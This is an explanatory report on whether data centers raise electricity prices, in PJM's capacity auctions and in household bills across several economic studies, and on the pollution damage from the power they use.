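New plants are arriving slowly, and PJM bought 6,831 megawatts less capacity than it needs to meet its standard of one shortage in ten years. An analyst at the consultancy Aurora Energy told Howland (2026), in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, that the system "doesn't work to bring online new capacity". State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) says one reason is that investors can't tell how much data center demand will appear, and PJM is considering major changes to the market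 in which they would sell.

### How much of the capacity price is due to data centers

PJM's independent monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the charges for 2028/29, or 38 percent, to data centers. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total to them, or 46 percent, BTW Media reports. The monitor makes such estimates by recalculating an auction without existing and forecast data center demand and taking the difference in total payments.

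This is a good way to estimate what would have happened without data centers, but the resulting $29.4 billion is not the cost of the plants that serve them. Much of it goes to plants that were already running, so it is largely a transfer to those plants' owners. Data centers themselves also pay part of the $29.4 billion.

The method would also attribute a large share of the cost to other customers. Suppose the price is $300 when peak demand is 100 gigawatts and $50 when it is 95. Removing 5 gigawatts of data centers would cut total payments by 84 percent, but so would removing 5 gigawatts of air conditioning, so the method would attribute 168 percent of the bill to the two groups together. The argument for singling out data centers is that their demand is new, while air conditioners were already part of the load.

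Some analysts put more of the blame on PJM. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reconstructed the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The estimate is hard to check because only paying subscribers of their firm, SemiAnalysis, can read the method. Even if it is right, it overlaps with the monitor's figure. Buying too much capacity costs far more when data centers have used up the surplus than when plants are plentiful, so the same dollars can be due to both PJM's errors and data center demand.

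In the auction for 2025/26, when the price first jumped, PJM also introduced a new way of counting how much each plant contributes, and the area served by Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, rejoined the auction. Comparing the price with the previous year's therefore exaggerates the effect of data centers. The monitor avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the same auction.

ITIF objects that data center growth has not produced the same price shock in regions that pay power plants only for the electricity they deliver. In a region with capacity payments, a forecast of AI demand can raise bills before anyone has built a data center. The objection is fair about timing, but power plants have to recover their costs with or without capacity payments. Texas has no capacity auction, and most of the increase for households in Zhou and colleagues' simulation comes from higher energy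 prices.

### Whether American pricing subsidizes AI

The economist Paul Krugman argues that the way the United States prices electricity subsidizes AI. Average-cost pricing can have that effect when new supply costs more than old. Suppose a utility's existing plants produce power for 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a new plant produces it for 9. If a data center takes the new plant's output and then accounts for a fifth of the utility's total sales, the average cost rises to 6.6 cents, and every customer pays that. The data center pays 2.4 cents less per kilowatt-hour than its power costs to supply, and other customers cover the difference by paying 0.6 cents more.

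In a wholesale market, everyone's price would rise toward 9 cents. Other customers would pay even more, but the data center would get no discount. The extra money would go to the owners of the old plants. The word "subsidy" therefore fits utilities that average their costs better than it fits PJM's auctions. It also fits the sharing of transmission costs, which is common in both kinds of region.

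The usual reply is that slow permitting and past underinvestment caused high prices. There is good evidence that data centers are not the only cause. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* lists grid hardening, disaster recovery, fuel prices and government mandates among the other causes. *Governing the Grid* describes decades of deferred choices about who plans and pays for the grid. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes that year's reserve shortfall to both data centers and global supply chain problems, and PJM is still working through a backlog of power plants waiting to connect.

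Past underinvestment weakens the case for charging data centers. If a 60-year-old line needs replacing whether or not a data center opens, the line's existing customers should expect to pay for most of the replacement. Slow permitting is a weaker reason not to charge data centers. If delays raise the cost of power from a new plant from 7 to 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, the efficient price for a new customer is 9 cents while the delays last. Faster permits would shrink the subsidy by bringing the cost of new plants closer to that of old ones, but they would not change the rule that makes existing customers share the difference.

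### If the data center never opens

Other customers face the greatest risk when a utility builds for a data center that never opens. In the example, the line and a plant at $2,000 per kilowatt cost $60 million a year. If the data center opens and pays 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, other customers come out $6 million ahead. If it never opens and the utility can't find another use for the equipment, other customers could owe the whole $60 million, or about $6 a month for an average household.

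The commission can instead bar the utility from charging customers for an investment the commission considers unwise. Shareholders then take the loss, and investors may ask for a higher return on later projects. Each additional percentage point of return on $100 million of equipment adds $1 million to the first year's bill.

Many utilities now ask large customers to sign long contracts that make them responsible for the cost of the equipment. Dominion, which serves more data centers than any other American distribution company, has told its regulator that these terms can't remove the risk that a customer will back out, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). The contracts also don't protect a utility if the customer can't pay. A canceled project can leave a utility that also owns power plants with an idle plant as well as an unused line.

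In PJM, independent companies own many of the plants and carry more of the long-term risk, but customers still pay for capacity based on forecasts that can change quickly. After the shortfall in July 2026, PJM planned a special purchase of about 6,800 megawatts of new supply. Federal regulators, concerned about who would pay, approved only part of the plan, and PJM delayed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). Utilities then lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers. By November, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

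If PJM had bought the full amount in September, someone would have been committed to paying for up to ten times as much new supply as the region may need. The July auction set the capacity price for 2028/29 before the forecasts fell. If the forecast used in that auction was also too high, households will pay more for capacity, partly because the forecast counted data centers that will never be built.

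## Whether household electricity bills have risen because of data centers

Most studies of past prices suggest that data centers have changed the typical American household's electricity bill by only a few dollars a month, but they disagree about whether bills rose or fell. The main exception is the PJM region, where capacity charges jumped in June 2025. Politicians have made bolder claims. *Data Centers and Electricity Prices* (McDonald 2026) reports that many advertisements in the 2026 midterm campaign blamed data centers for higher prices, while Energy Secretary Chris Wright called them a "massive force to reduce the price of electricity."

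### Price trends across the states

Average residential electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025. These figures come from a literature review by the Center on Global Energy Policy, which received support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Prices rose sharply in California, Maine and Maryland, but inflation-adjusted prices fell in Iowa, Nebraska and Nevada between 2019 and 2025.

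Data centers don't explain well why electricity prices have risen more in some states than in others. They use more than 20 percent of Virginia's electricity, yet residential prices there rose about as much as the national average between 2015 and 2024. In California, where data centers grew slowly relative to other demand, average prices rose by nearly 40 percent from 2021 to 2024, largely because of wildfire costs.

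Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that growth in electricity use was associated with lower retail prices from 2019 to 2024, according to AEI's *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills*. The PJM region was an exception, according to *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, a 2026 review by the consultancy E3.

This correlation doesn't prove that data centers held prices down. Developers look for cheap power, so a data center could raise the price in a cheap state and the state could still be cheaper than others. Developers also want to connect quickly, and utilities that can build fast enough may have higher costs, which could make data centers appear to raise prices more than they do. To find the effect of data centers, researchers have to estimate what prices would have been without them.

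### How a new customer can lower rates

Under average-cost pricing, a new customer can lower everyone's rate even though supplying that customer costs money. A data center increases both the utility's costs and its sales. The R Street Institute explains that the rate falls if sales grow by a larger percentage than costs, and rises if costs grow by a larger percentage.

Suppose a utility spends $1.2 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so its average rate is 12 cents. Fuel and other running costs account for 4 of the 12 cents. The other 8 pay for plants, lines and staff that cost the same however much electricity people use. A data center then buys another 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a steady draw of about 114 megawatts. If the utility has spare capacity, its costs rise by only $40 million, and the average rate falls to 11.3 cents ($1.24 billion divided by 11 billion kilowatt-hours).

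The average falls whenever the new supply costs less than the current average rate. In the appendix to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Asa Watten, John Bistline and Geoffrey Blanford derive a condition that amounts to

*p* > *m* + (1 + *g*)*k*,

where *p* is the current average rate, *m* is the short-run marginal cost, *k* is the cost of new capacity per kilowatt-hour after subtracting any running costs it saves, and *g* is the reserve that the grid has to hold. With spare capacity, the last term disappears.

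They illustrate the condition with a gas plant. Wholesale power in the Northeast cost about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2014 to 2016. The fixed cost of a new gas plant typically adds about 2 cents, but the current equipment shortage raises that by about 60 percent, to 3.2 cents. A 15 percent reserve brings the capacity cost to 3.7 cents. Power and capacity together then cost 7.7 cents, well below the national average rate of 12 cents in those years.

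That total leaves out new power lines. The condition also applies to the average rate across all customers, including the data center, and data centers usually pay less than that average. The table shows what happens if the data center in the example pays 7 cents.

| Cost of supplying the data center, per kilowatt-hour | Average rate over all customers | Rate for everyone except the data center |
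|---|---|---|
| 4 cents (spare capacity) | 11.3 cents | 11.7 cents |
| 8 cents (new gas plant) | 11.6 cents | 12.1 cents |
| 14 cents (scarce plants and new lines) | 12.2 cents | 12.7 cents |

When supply costs 8 cents, the average rate falls but rates for all other customers rise slightly. A supporter of the data center could truthfully say that average rates fell, and an opponent that households pay more. NRDC calls such claims "as much a matter of perspective as math." Studies that measure residential prices separately are therefore more useful for judging the effect on households.

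The utility in the example owns its power plants. If it bought power in a wholesale market instead, the higher market price would reduce existing customers' gain and could turn it into a loss.

### Evidence that rates fell

Among the researchers behind the main studies, only Watten, Blanford and Bistline conclude that data centers lowered residential rates, by about 6 percent from 2019 to 2024. Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities largely fund, and Bistline works at the carbon-accounting company Watershed.

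To account for developers choosing states with cheap electricity, the researchers use an instrumental variable, which is something that affects where data centers go but has no other connection to electricity prices. They use the length of highway that the 1947 plan for the interstate system assigned to each state. Fiber-optic cables, which data centers need, usually run along interstates, and the 1947 planners could not have been responding to electricity prices in 2020. Highways also affect population and economic activity, so the researchers adjust for both.

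Using data for 48 states from 2015 to 2024, they estimate that each 1 percent increase in data center capacity lowers the average residential price by 0.035 percent. They put the growth in capacity in the average household's state at 160 percent from 2019 to 2024, and 160 times 0.035 is 5.6, which rounds to the 6 percent reduction. The 160 percent is actually a difference of 1.6 in natural logarithms, which means capacity grew about fivefold, but the estimated price reduction is still between 5 and 6 percent. A doubling of capacity would lower prices by about 2.4 percent, less than the 3.5 percent the paper gives.

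The 6 percent figure also combines growth from one period with an estimate from another. When Watten and colleagues use only the years 2019 to 2024, the effect is half as large, so the same growth in capacity would have lowered rates by roughly 3 percent.

The first-stage F statistic, which measures how well an instrument predicts the variable it stands in for, is 7.9 for the full ten years and 21.6 for 2019 to 2024. Economists often treat a value below 10 as a warning that the instrument is weak. A weak instrument can produce an estimate that is far off and a margin of error that is too narrow, so the researchers report a confidence interval that remains valid with a weak instrument. It runs from 0.014 to 0.121 percent lower prices for each 1 percent of capacity. The weakness therefore makes the size of the effect very uncertain but doesn't explain why the effect is negative.

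A more serious doubt is whether highways are connected to electricity prices in some way other than through data centers. The 1947 plan never changes, so it can't explain changes in a state's prices over time. The estimate instead depends on comparing price levels between states in the same region. If states with a lot of highway for their population and economy already had cheap power before the data centers arrived, this method would wrongly attribute their low prices to data centers.

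The researchers also examined how prices changed from one year to the next. The instrument is very strong in this analysis, with an F statistic of 97, and the estimated effect is zero, with a very small margin of error. To explain this, they suggest that data centers take time to lower prices. This is plausible because utilities change their rates slowly, but the estimate would also be zero if the price differences existed before the data centers did.

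Another study that relies on fiber reached the opposite conclusion. Fernando Alvarez and coauthors predicted each county's data center growth partly from its distance to the main long-distance fiber network, combined with the growth of data center revenue abroad. They found that data centers raised electricity prices, employment and house prices, according to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Data centers are good* (2026). Distance to fiber predicts where a data center will go better than the length of a state's highways does, but electricity rates usually cover much more than one county.

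Watten and colleagues also found that when electricity use by a state's commercial and industrial customers grew by 10 percent, households' average rate tended to fall by about 1 percent. This is evidence against the idea that households generally subsidize business customers, but it is a correlation, and it covers all businesses, most of which are not data centers.

### Evidence that rates rose

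In *Who Pays for Growth?*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) working paper, Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026) examined how the arrival of data centers between 2010 and 2024 related to utilities' prices, investment and dealings with regulators. They found that a data center's arrival raised residential rates by 2.1 percent and average rates for all customers by 2.7 percent.

The evidence on investment supports the explanation that rates rose because utilities built more after data centers arrived, and regulators allowed them to earn a return on a larger amount of equipment, the *B* in the revenue formula *R* = *O* + *D* + *iB*. Rates rose less where the data center led to fuller use of the equipment, as average-cost pricing predicts. The increase was larger in states with wholesale competition, where customers are more exposed to the market price.

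Average rates rose by 5.6 percent at investor-owned utilities, the private companies that serve most Americans. This figure covers all customers, so it is not an estimate for households. EconoTimes reports that the effect was smaller at publicly owned utilities and that cooperatives had no increase.

*Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of a more recent period, 2020 to 2025, by Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania. They examined 385 data centers and the 42 utilities that serve them. They estimate that the new data centers raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, about 4 percent of the total increase over those years, and industrial prices by $5.40, about 15 percent of the increase.

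According to the Kleinman Center's *Watts behind the AI revolution*, the project uses difference-in-differences and synthetic control. Difference-in-differences compares price changes at utilities that gained data centers with those at utilities that did not. Synthetic control builds a comparison from a weighted mix of other utilities whose earlier prices moved in the same way. Both methods fail if something else, such as a storm, affects one group more than the other at the same time.

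The increases came from colocation centers, which rent space to other companies. Data centers owned by the big technology companies had no detectable effect on prices. This may be because a technology company that builds a huge site for itself agrees in its contract to pay for more of the grid upgrades, but the result doesn't establish that. The larger industrial effect may also reflect the prices data centers themselves pay, because some states classify them as industrial customers.

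Netessine told the Washington Post that most of the increase in prices comes from the cost of natural gas, an aging grid, and damage from wildfires and hurricanes, as quoted in Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026). Until April 2026, he worked part-time for Amazon as an Amazon Scholar, a position for academics. Harvard says the researchers received no funding for the work from the companies they discuss. The Kleinman Center, an energy policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, funded the Pennsylvania researchers' project.

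Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California studied utilities' retail prices from 2015 to 2025 and found that doubling a utility's data center capacity was associated with a 0.62 percent increase in residential prices, or $1.00 to $1.06 per megawatt-hour. The effect was mainly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities. They found no statistically significant effect at investor-owned utilities, which serve 68 percent of retail customers.

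Ryu and Hiatt describe the retail results as associations because fast-growing areas may attract data centers and also have rising rates for unrelated reasons, in which case the true effect would be smaller. They also studied wholesale prices in 55 zones outside California and found an increase of $3.44 per megawatt-hour in the year after a data center opened, more than three times the retail effect of a doubling. Utilities buy some of their power under long contracts and spread the cost of the rest over all their customers, which delays and dilutes such increases.

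Hiatt also helped write NCEA's summary of these results, *Rising Electricity Rates*. NCEA, a think tank critical of wind and solar mandates, blames rising rates on the loss of power plants that can run on demand. The USC results don't test that explanation.

A working paper from Georgia Tech found a small average increase in retail rates after the first data center opened in a county, but E3 notes that this increase appeared only in some counties. The estimates were weaker or not statistically significant in counties where the costs are more likely to spread to neighboring areas.

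### Household bills near data centers

The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026), by Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University and collaborators, examines whether people who live near a new data center pay more for electricity. It combines census data on household electricity bills in 22,834 ZIP code areas across 24 states with records of 2,277 data centers, from 2014 to 2024. The lab funded the work.

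Bills initially appeared to be $2.09 a month higher where a data center had opened, on an average bill of about $164. Comparing only areas with similar earlier bills reduced the difference to 90 cents, and adjusting for income instead reduced it to $1.84. Neither of these smaller differences was statistically significant.

ZIP codes are a poor unit for this question because a utility normally charges the same rates across its whole territory, so the researchers repeated the analysis by utility. The average utility's bills rose by 35 cents a month, but when the researchers weighted utilities by number of households, bills fell by $2.00. Neither result differs reliably from zero. The opposite signs show that the effect at a typical utility can differ from the effect on a typical household, because a few large utilities serve so many people.

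### The results on one scale

The next table converts the results to dollars a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. At the July 2026 average price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, the household pays about $183. Prices were lower during most of the years these studies cover, so the same percentages would have meant fewer dollars then.

| Study | Years | What changed | Effect on residential rates or bills | Dollars a month |
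|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, full-period estimate | 2015–2024 | Growth in data center capacity from 2019 to 2024 | −6% | −$11 |
| EPRI, later years only | 2019–2024 | The same growth | About −3% | −$5 |
| MIT | 2010–2024 | A data center enters | +2.1% | +$3.80 |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania | 2020–2025 | Data centers added at 42 utilities | +$1.70 per megawatt-hour | +$1.70 |
| USC | 2015–2025 | A utility's data center capacity doubles | +$1.00 to $1.06 per megawatt-hour | +$1.00 to $1.06 |
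| Rutgers, by utility | 2014–2024 | A data center opens | Not statistically significant | −$2.00 to +$0.35, at actual use |

The Harvard and Pennsylvania figure of 4 percent is a share of the price increase, while the MIT figure of 2.1 percent is a rise in the rate itself. If the $1.70 per megawatt-hour attributed to data centers is 4 percent of the increase, residential prices rose by about $42 per megawatt-hour in total. The $1.70 is only about 1 percent of a current bill, so the MIT estimate of the data centers' effect is about twice as large.

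The MIT and Harvard results are also limited to utilities that gained data centers. Some households are served by other utilities, so the direct effect on the average American is smaller, unless higher wholesale prices reach those households too.

The USC figure depends on how much capacity grows. In EPRI's data, national data center capacity grew to 3.5 times its 2019 level by 2024, which is about 1.8 doublings. If capacity at every utility had grown at that rate, the effect would be about $1.90 a month. That is close to the Harvard and Pennsylvania result and to the upper estimate by Kay and colleagues for wholesale prices, which would add $2 a month if utilities passed it on in full. The table omits the Cornell estimate that data centers paid 38 percent of related grid costs in 2025, because that estimate shows how one year's costs were divided, not how much bills rose.

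These amounts are small compared with the total increase in bills. At the Harvard and Pennsylvania utilities, the household in the table pays about $42 a month more than in 2020. Even the MIT estimate, the largest increase, would account for less than a tenth of that.

### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree most about which types of utility saw increases. MIT's researchers found the largest increases at investor-owned utilities and none at cooperatives, while USC's found increases at cooperatives and city-owned utilities and none at investor-owned ones. Both teams offer a reasonable explanation. Investor-owned utilities have a profit motive to build more when a data center arrives. Cooperatives and city utilities are small and have fewer ways to protect themselves from rising wholesale prices.

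Some of the conflict may come from what each team measured. MIT measured the effect of a data center's arrival, and the first one in an area may need an expensive new substation. USC measured the effect of a doubling, often in places that already had data centers and much of the necessary equipment. The MIT data also go back to 2010, when data centers were much smaller. But these differences alone don't explain why the results for the two types of utility are reversed between the studies, and nobody has yet run both methods on the same data.

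Studies also differ in how they measure the price. EPRI divides a state's residential revenue by its residential sales, which combines utilities that have many data centers with utilities that have none. Rutgers uses the bills that households report, which rise when people use more electricity even if the rate stays the same. Bills near a data center could therefore rise because residents' incomes rose and they used more electricity.

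The role of existing capacity is also less clear than the theory suggests. MIT's result fits the theory, since rates rose less where utilities' use of their equipment improved. But Rana and colleagues found smaller increases for households at utilities that already used their equipment heavily, even though these utilities would seem to have less room for a new customer. One possible reason is that they already served large factories and had experience setting rates for them. The study did find smaller increases at utilities with that experience.

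When a data center raises electricity prices across state lines, any study that compares places misses the part of the increase they share. If a data center in Virginia raises prices by $5 in Virginia and $4 in New Jersey, a comparison of the two states finds an effect of only $1. Watten and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of data centers in neighboring states, but their instrument had almost no power to predict those data centers (F statistic below 1). Their method also misses nationwide effects, such as a higher price for natural gas. They expect the effect on gas prices to be small because power plants burned only about 2 percent of the country's gas to supply data centers in 2024.

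Comparing places with more and fewer data centers can miss a large cost that is spread across a region, as in PJM. New Jersey households' bills rose by 17 to 20 percent in June 2025, after PJM's capacity price increased ninefold, according to *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey’s Electric Bills?* (2026), a follow-up to the Rutgers study. New Jersey has only 50 of the data centers in the Rutgers sample, mostly older buildings for banks and telephone companies, while Virginia has 552. PJM's market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that year's $14.7 billion in capacity payments to data center demand across the region. If that share is about right for New Jersey, data centers raised bills there by more than 10 percent, several times the largest increase in the table.

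The monitor's method includes effects on people who live far from any data center, which a comparison of places does not. Like the monitor's later estimates, the result reflects what customers would have paid without data centers, not the cost of supplying them.

Industry ties don't explain the disagreement well. EPRI, which depends on utilities, found the largest benefit. But the Rutgers study, with funding from a state policy lab, found no reliable effect, and Netessine's team found an increase even though he had worked for Amazon. The choice of comparison seems to matter more.

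### Costs that have not reached bills

A utility usually has to finish a power line, apply to its regulator and wait for a decision before it can charge customers for the line. The Rutgers researchers saw signs of higher bills four to five years after a data center opened. The evidence for this delay is weak, because they could follow only a few places for that long and the pattern did not appear clearly in the analysis by utility. If the delay is real, data centers that opened in 2023 will have their main effect on bills in 2027 and 2028, too late for a study that ends in 2024 to detect.

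Delay could also help explain EPRI's result. A new data center may start paying its bills, and so share the utility's fixed costs, before the utility finishes the equipment needed to meet growing demand. Rates would then fall at first and rise later. A utility may instead build early for a customer that takes years to reach full use, in which case existing customers pay first and benefit later.

Most of the data centers in the Rutgers sample predate the current wave of AI construction, while some planned sites would draw close to a gigawatt. A utility that can supply 50 megawatts from spare capacity may need a new power plant and transmission lines for a customer 20 times as large. In the example of average-cost pricing, that change alone would move the monthly bill of a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours from $3 lower to between $1 and $7 higher.

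Virginia's legislative auditors similarly found in 2024 that the state's rates were then dividing costs appropriately among customers, including data centers, but warned that future growth could raise residential bills unless the rates changed. Watten and colleagues also warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers, tariffs on solar panels and stalled federal permits could make new supply cost more than old supply, which would reverse the effect they found. They suggest delaying data centers' connections or charging them for the inflated cost until the shortages ease.

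Those shortages are hard to avoid because, according to the Rutgers follow-up, a data center takes two to three years to build and a power plant takes six to seven. PJM expects 70 gigawatts of new demand from large customers by 2038, and owners have closed 15 gigawatts of older plants since 2022.

PJM's auctions have already set a capacity price of $333.44 per megawatt-day for the year that starts in June 2027, 24 percent above the price that led to New Jersey's increase in 2025. Many households in the region will pay more for capacity in 2027 than they did after that increase, even if data centers had no effect on their bills before 2025.

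## Pollution from the electricity AI uses

Pollution from the electricity that American data centers used in 2025 caused about $25 billion of damage, according to *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026), a working paper by an economist at Carnegie Mellon University. That is about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, not far below what large customers pay for the power. The damage from one ordinary chat prompt is about three thousandths of a cent. Most of this damage is an external cost, because few American power plants pay for the harm their emissions do.

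### From power use to damage

When a data center draws more power, the grid operator usually increases output at a gas or coal plant, since wind, solar and nuclear plants already produce as much as they can. In 2023, American gas plants emitted an average of 437 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and coal plants 1,050 (Dunkle Werner and Levinson, 2025, *Greenhouse Gases Resulting from Grid-Connected Electricity Demand*). Coal produced 15 percent of the country's electricity in 2024 but almost half of the power sector's carbon dioxide, according to EconoFact.

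Burning these fuels also releases nitrogen oxides and, mainly from coal, sulfur dioxide and soot. In the air the gases form fine particles, which can drift for hundreds of miles and raise the risk of death for people who breathe them. Muller calculates the additional deaths in each county and age group as

*M* = *Nγ*(1 − 1/exp(*β*Δ)),

where *N* is the number of people, *γ* is the share who would die in a normal year, Δ is the increase in fine particles, and *β* is the strength of the link between particles and deaths. Suppose a county has a million people, of whom 10,000 die in a normal year, and the particles rise by 0.05 micrograms per cubic meter. If each additional 10 micrograms raises the death rate by 6 percent, about three more people die each year.

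Muller values each death at $10 million. Economists derive this number, the value of a statistical life, from surveys and from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

Muller values climate damage using the social cost of carbon, which is today's value of all the future harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide. The main estimate uses about $190 a ton, a figure the Environmental Protection Agency published in 2023, and a second version uses an earlier government figure of about $50. Much of the gap comes from the discount rate, which determines how much future harm counts today. A $1,000 loss 100 years from now counts as $138 today at 2 percent a year, roughly the rate behind the higher figure, and $52 at 3 percent, the rate behind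 the lower one.

### Muller's estimate

Muller starts from commercial data on about 2,800 data centers operating in the third quarter of 2025. He assumes each runs at 55 percent of its capacity all year, which gives a total of 251 terawatt-hours, between 5 and 6 percent of the country's electricity. He then multiplies each center's electricity use by the average emissions per megawatt-hour in its part of the grid.

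The damage comes to $24.6 billion, of which $20.0 billion is from greenhouse gases and $4.6 billion from local air pollution. About four-fifths of the total is therefore climate damage, which falls on people all over the world and mostly in the future. In news coverage, Bove (2026) blurs this split by referring to the total as "the $25 billion in health costs" in *Data centers are dealing hidden damage to environmental and public health*.

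| Assumption | Total damage | Damage per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | $24.6 billion | 9.8 cents |
| Data centers run at 75 percent of capacity | $33.6 billion | 9.8 cents |
| Stronger link between particles and deaths | $30.7 billion | 12.2 cents |
| Carbon at $50 a ton | $9.9 billion | 3.9 cents |

Muller estimates the damage at $10 billion to $33 billion. The top figure is for busier data centers, which use more electricity and do proportionally more damage, so the damage per kilowatt-hour is the same. The range relevant to the price of power is 4 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, and most of that spread comes from the value placed on carbon.

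AI is responsible for only part of the total. The data include 121 cryptocurrency mines, which use a fifth of the electricity. Without them, the total falls to about 200 terawatt-hours and $19.5 billion of damage. Muller attributes 15 percent of all the electricity to AI, based on a 2025 publication by the International Energy Agency. That share amounts to 38 terawatt-hours and $3.7 billion of damage, but it is probably out of date. If AI servers use 31 percent of data center electricity, as Gartner forecast for the world in 2026, their share of the 2025 damage would be $7.6 billion. Data centers that developers were planning in late 2025 would add $20.8 billion of damage a year if they all opened.

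Muller also compares the damage with what AI might add to the economy. The $3.7 billion is 2.4 percent of the gain if AI raises American output by 0.5 percent, and about 12 percent if it raises output by only 0.1 percent. This suggests that AI as a whole is worth its pollution if it produces gains of this size, though individual uses can still be worth less than the harm they cause.

### The cost per kilowatt-hour and per prompt

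Dividing $25 billion by 250 terawatt-hours gives 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The average commercial customer paid 13.4 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, and many data centers pay less. In six of the ten states where data centers do the most damage, the damage per kilowatt-hour exceeds the average commercial price. In Iowa, for example, the damage is 15.2 cents and the price is 11.0 cents.

The table applies 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to the uses of AI described earlier.

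| Use | Electricity | Pollution damage |
|---|---|---|
| One chat prompt | 0.3 watt-hours | 0.003 cents |
| Ten chat prompts a day for a year | 1.1 kilowatt-hours | 11 cents |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 watt-hours | 1.5 cents |
| A year of heavy use of coding agents | 1,100 kilowatt-hours | $110 |

Pollution from the electricity AI uses does little damage per prompt, but adding the cost of that damage to the price of electricity would nearly double it. A data center owner would certainly notice the increase, but few users would, because electricity is such a small part of what AI costs. The list price of a short prompt on GPT-5.6 Luna would rise from 0.06 cents to 0.063 cents, and a coding task that costs $1.80 on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $1.82.

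### Other estimates of deaths

At $10 million per death, Muller's $4.6 billion for local pollution corresponds to about 460 deaths a year. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand*, estimate 650 deaths for 2023, an earlier year when data centers used less power. They simulated which plants supplied the data centers and how the pollution moved and reacted in the atmosphere. They attribute 513 of the deaths to fine particles and 137 to ozone, which Muller leaves out. At the same value per death, the total would be $6.5 billion.

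Coal is one likely reason for the higher number. In the simulation, demand from data centers leads coal plants in the Midwest to run more, and ammonia in the air there helps particles form. Muller's regional averages include wind, solar and nuclear plants, which dilute the effect of coal. The link between particles and deaths is also uncertain. When Muller tested a stronger link, the estimate of local damage rose to $10.7 billion, or about 1,070 deaths.

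*Health-Informed Computing* (2024) forecasts 1,300 deaths, about 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms, other illnesses, and more than $20 billion in health costs for 2028 if the industry grows quickly. Together, the studies suggest that data centers' grid power now causes at least several hundred early deaths a year in the United States. Many of these deaths occur far from any data center because electricity and smoke both cross state lines.

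### Average and marginal emissions

By using average emission rates, Muller treats data centers like every other customer, as users of a typical mix of power plants. This is a fair way to divide up existing pollution, but it doesn't measure how much pollution would change if data centers used more or less electricity. Measuring that requires the marginal emission rate, which is the change in emissions when demand changes by one unit.

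Like marginal cost, the marginal rate has a short-run and a long-run version. In the short run, the extra power comes mostly from existing gas and coal plants, while in the long run some of it comes from new wind and solar plants. Dunkle Werner and Levinson took all three rates for 2025 from Cambium, a federal energy laboratory's model of the American grid. The table converts these rates into climate damage.

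| Emission rate | Kilograms per megawatt-hour | Damage per kilowatt-hour at $50 a ton | At $190 a ton | One 0.3 watt-hour prompt at $190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 368 | 1.8 cents | 7.0 cents | 0.0021 cents |
| Long-run marginal | 491 | 2.5 cents | 9.3 cents | 0.0028 cents |
| Short-run marginal | 774 | 3.9 cents | 14.7 cents | 0.0044 cents |

Local air pollution adds about 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour at Muller's average rates, and probably more at marginal ones.

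The short-run rate suits a decision such as whether to run a job tonight or tomorrow. The long-run rate is a better guide for a lasting increase in AI use, and by that measure Muller's estimate is slightly too low. But the long-run rate assumes that companies can build what they need and that the 2022 clean-power tax credits stay in place. Turbines and grid connections are scarce, and Congress cut back the credits for wind and solar in 2025, so the true rate for the next few years probably lies between the short-run and long-run rates.

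*Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) modeled the effect of adding 10 to 150 gigawatts of constant demand to the grid under the 2025 law, first with only the plants that existed in 2024 and then with new construction allowed. In both cases, the power that served the new demand was more carbon-intensive than the existing grid. Allowing construction reduced the carbon intensity of that power by at most 24 percent, less than the 37 percent gap between the short-run and long-run rates in the table. When the added demand exceeded 50 gigawatts, gas plants made up most of the new construction.

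A cleaner grid has not solved the problem so far. Holland, Kotchen and colleagues (2022) found in *Why marginal CO2 emissions are not decreasing for US electricity* that average emissions had fallen but marginal emissions, those from supplying one more unit of electricity, had not. A new wind farm lowers the average immediately, but it changes the marginal rate only in hours when wind, rather than gas or coal, would supply the next unit.

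Marginal rates have limits too. If researchers apply them to every customer, they can assign far more pollution than power plants produce. *One number per hour is not enough* (2026) cites a test in which this kind of accounting assigned more than twice the system's actual emissions. The rates can also mislead when demand changes by a large amount. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2025) simulated adding a constant load of 200 megawatts at randomly chosen points on the grid, and emissions rose 14 percent more than the marginal rates predicted, a fairly small error. But *One number per hour is not enough* reports that when a data center load in the PJM region jumps or drops by a gigawatt, the marginal rate misstates the change in emissions in 60 to 83 percent of hours.

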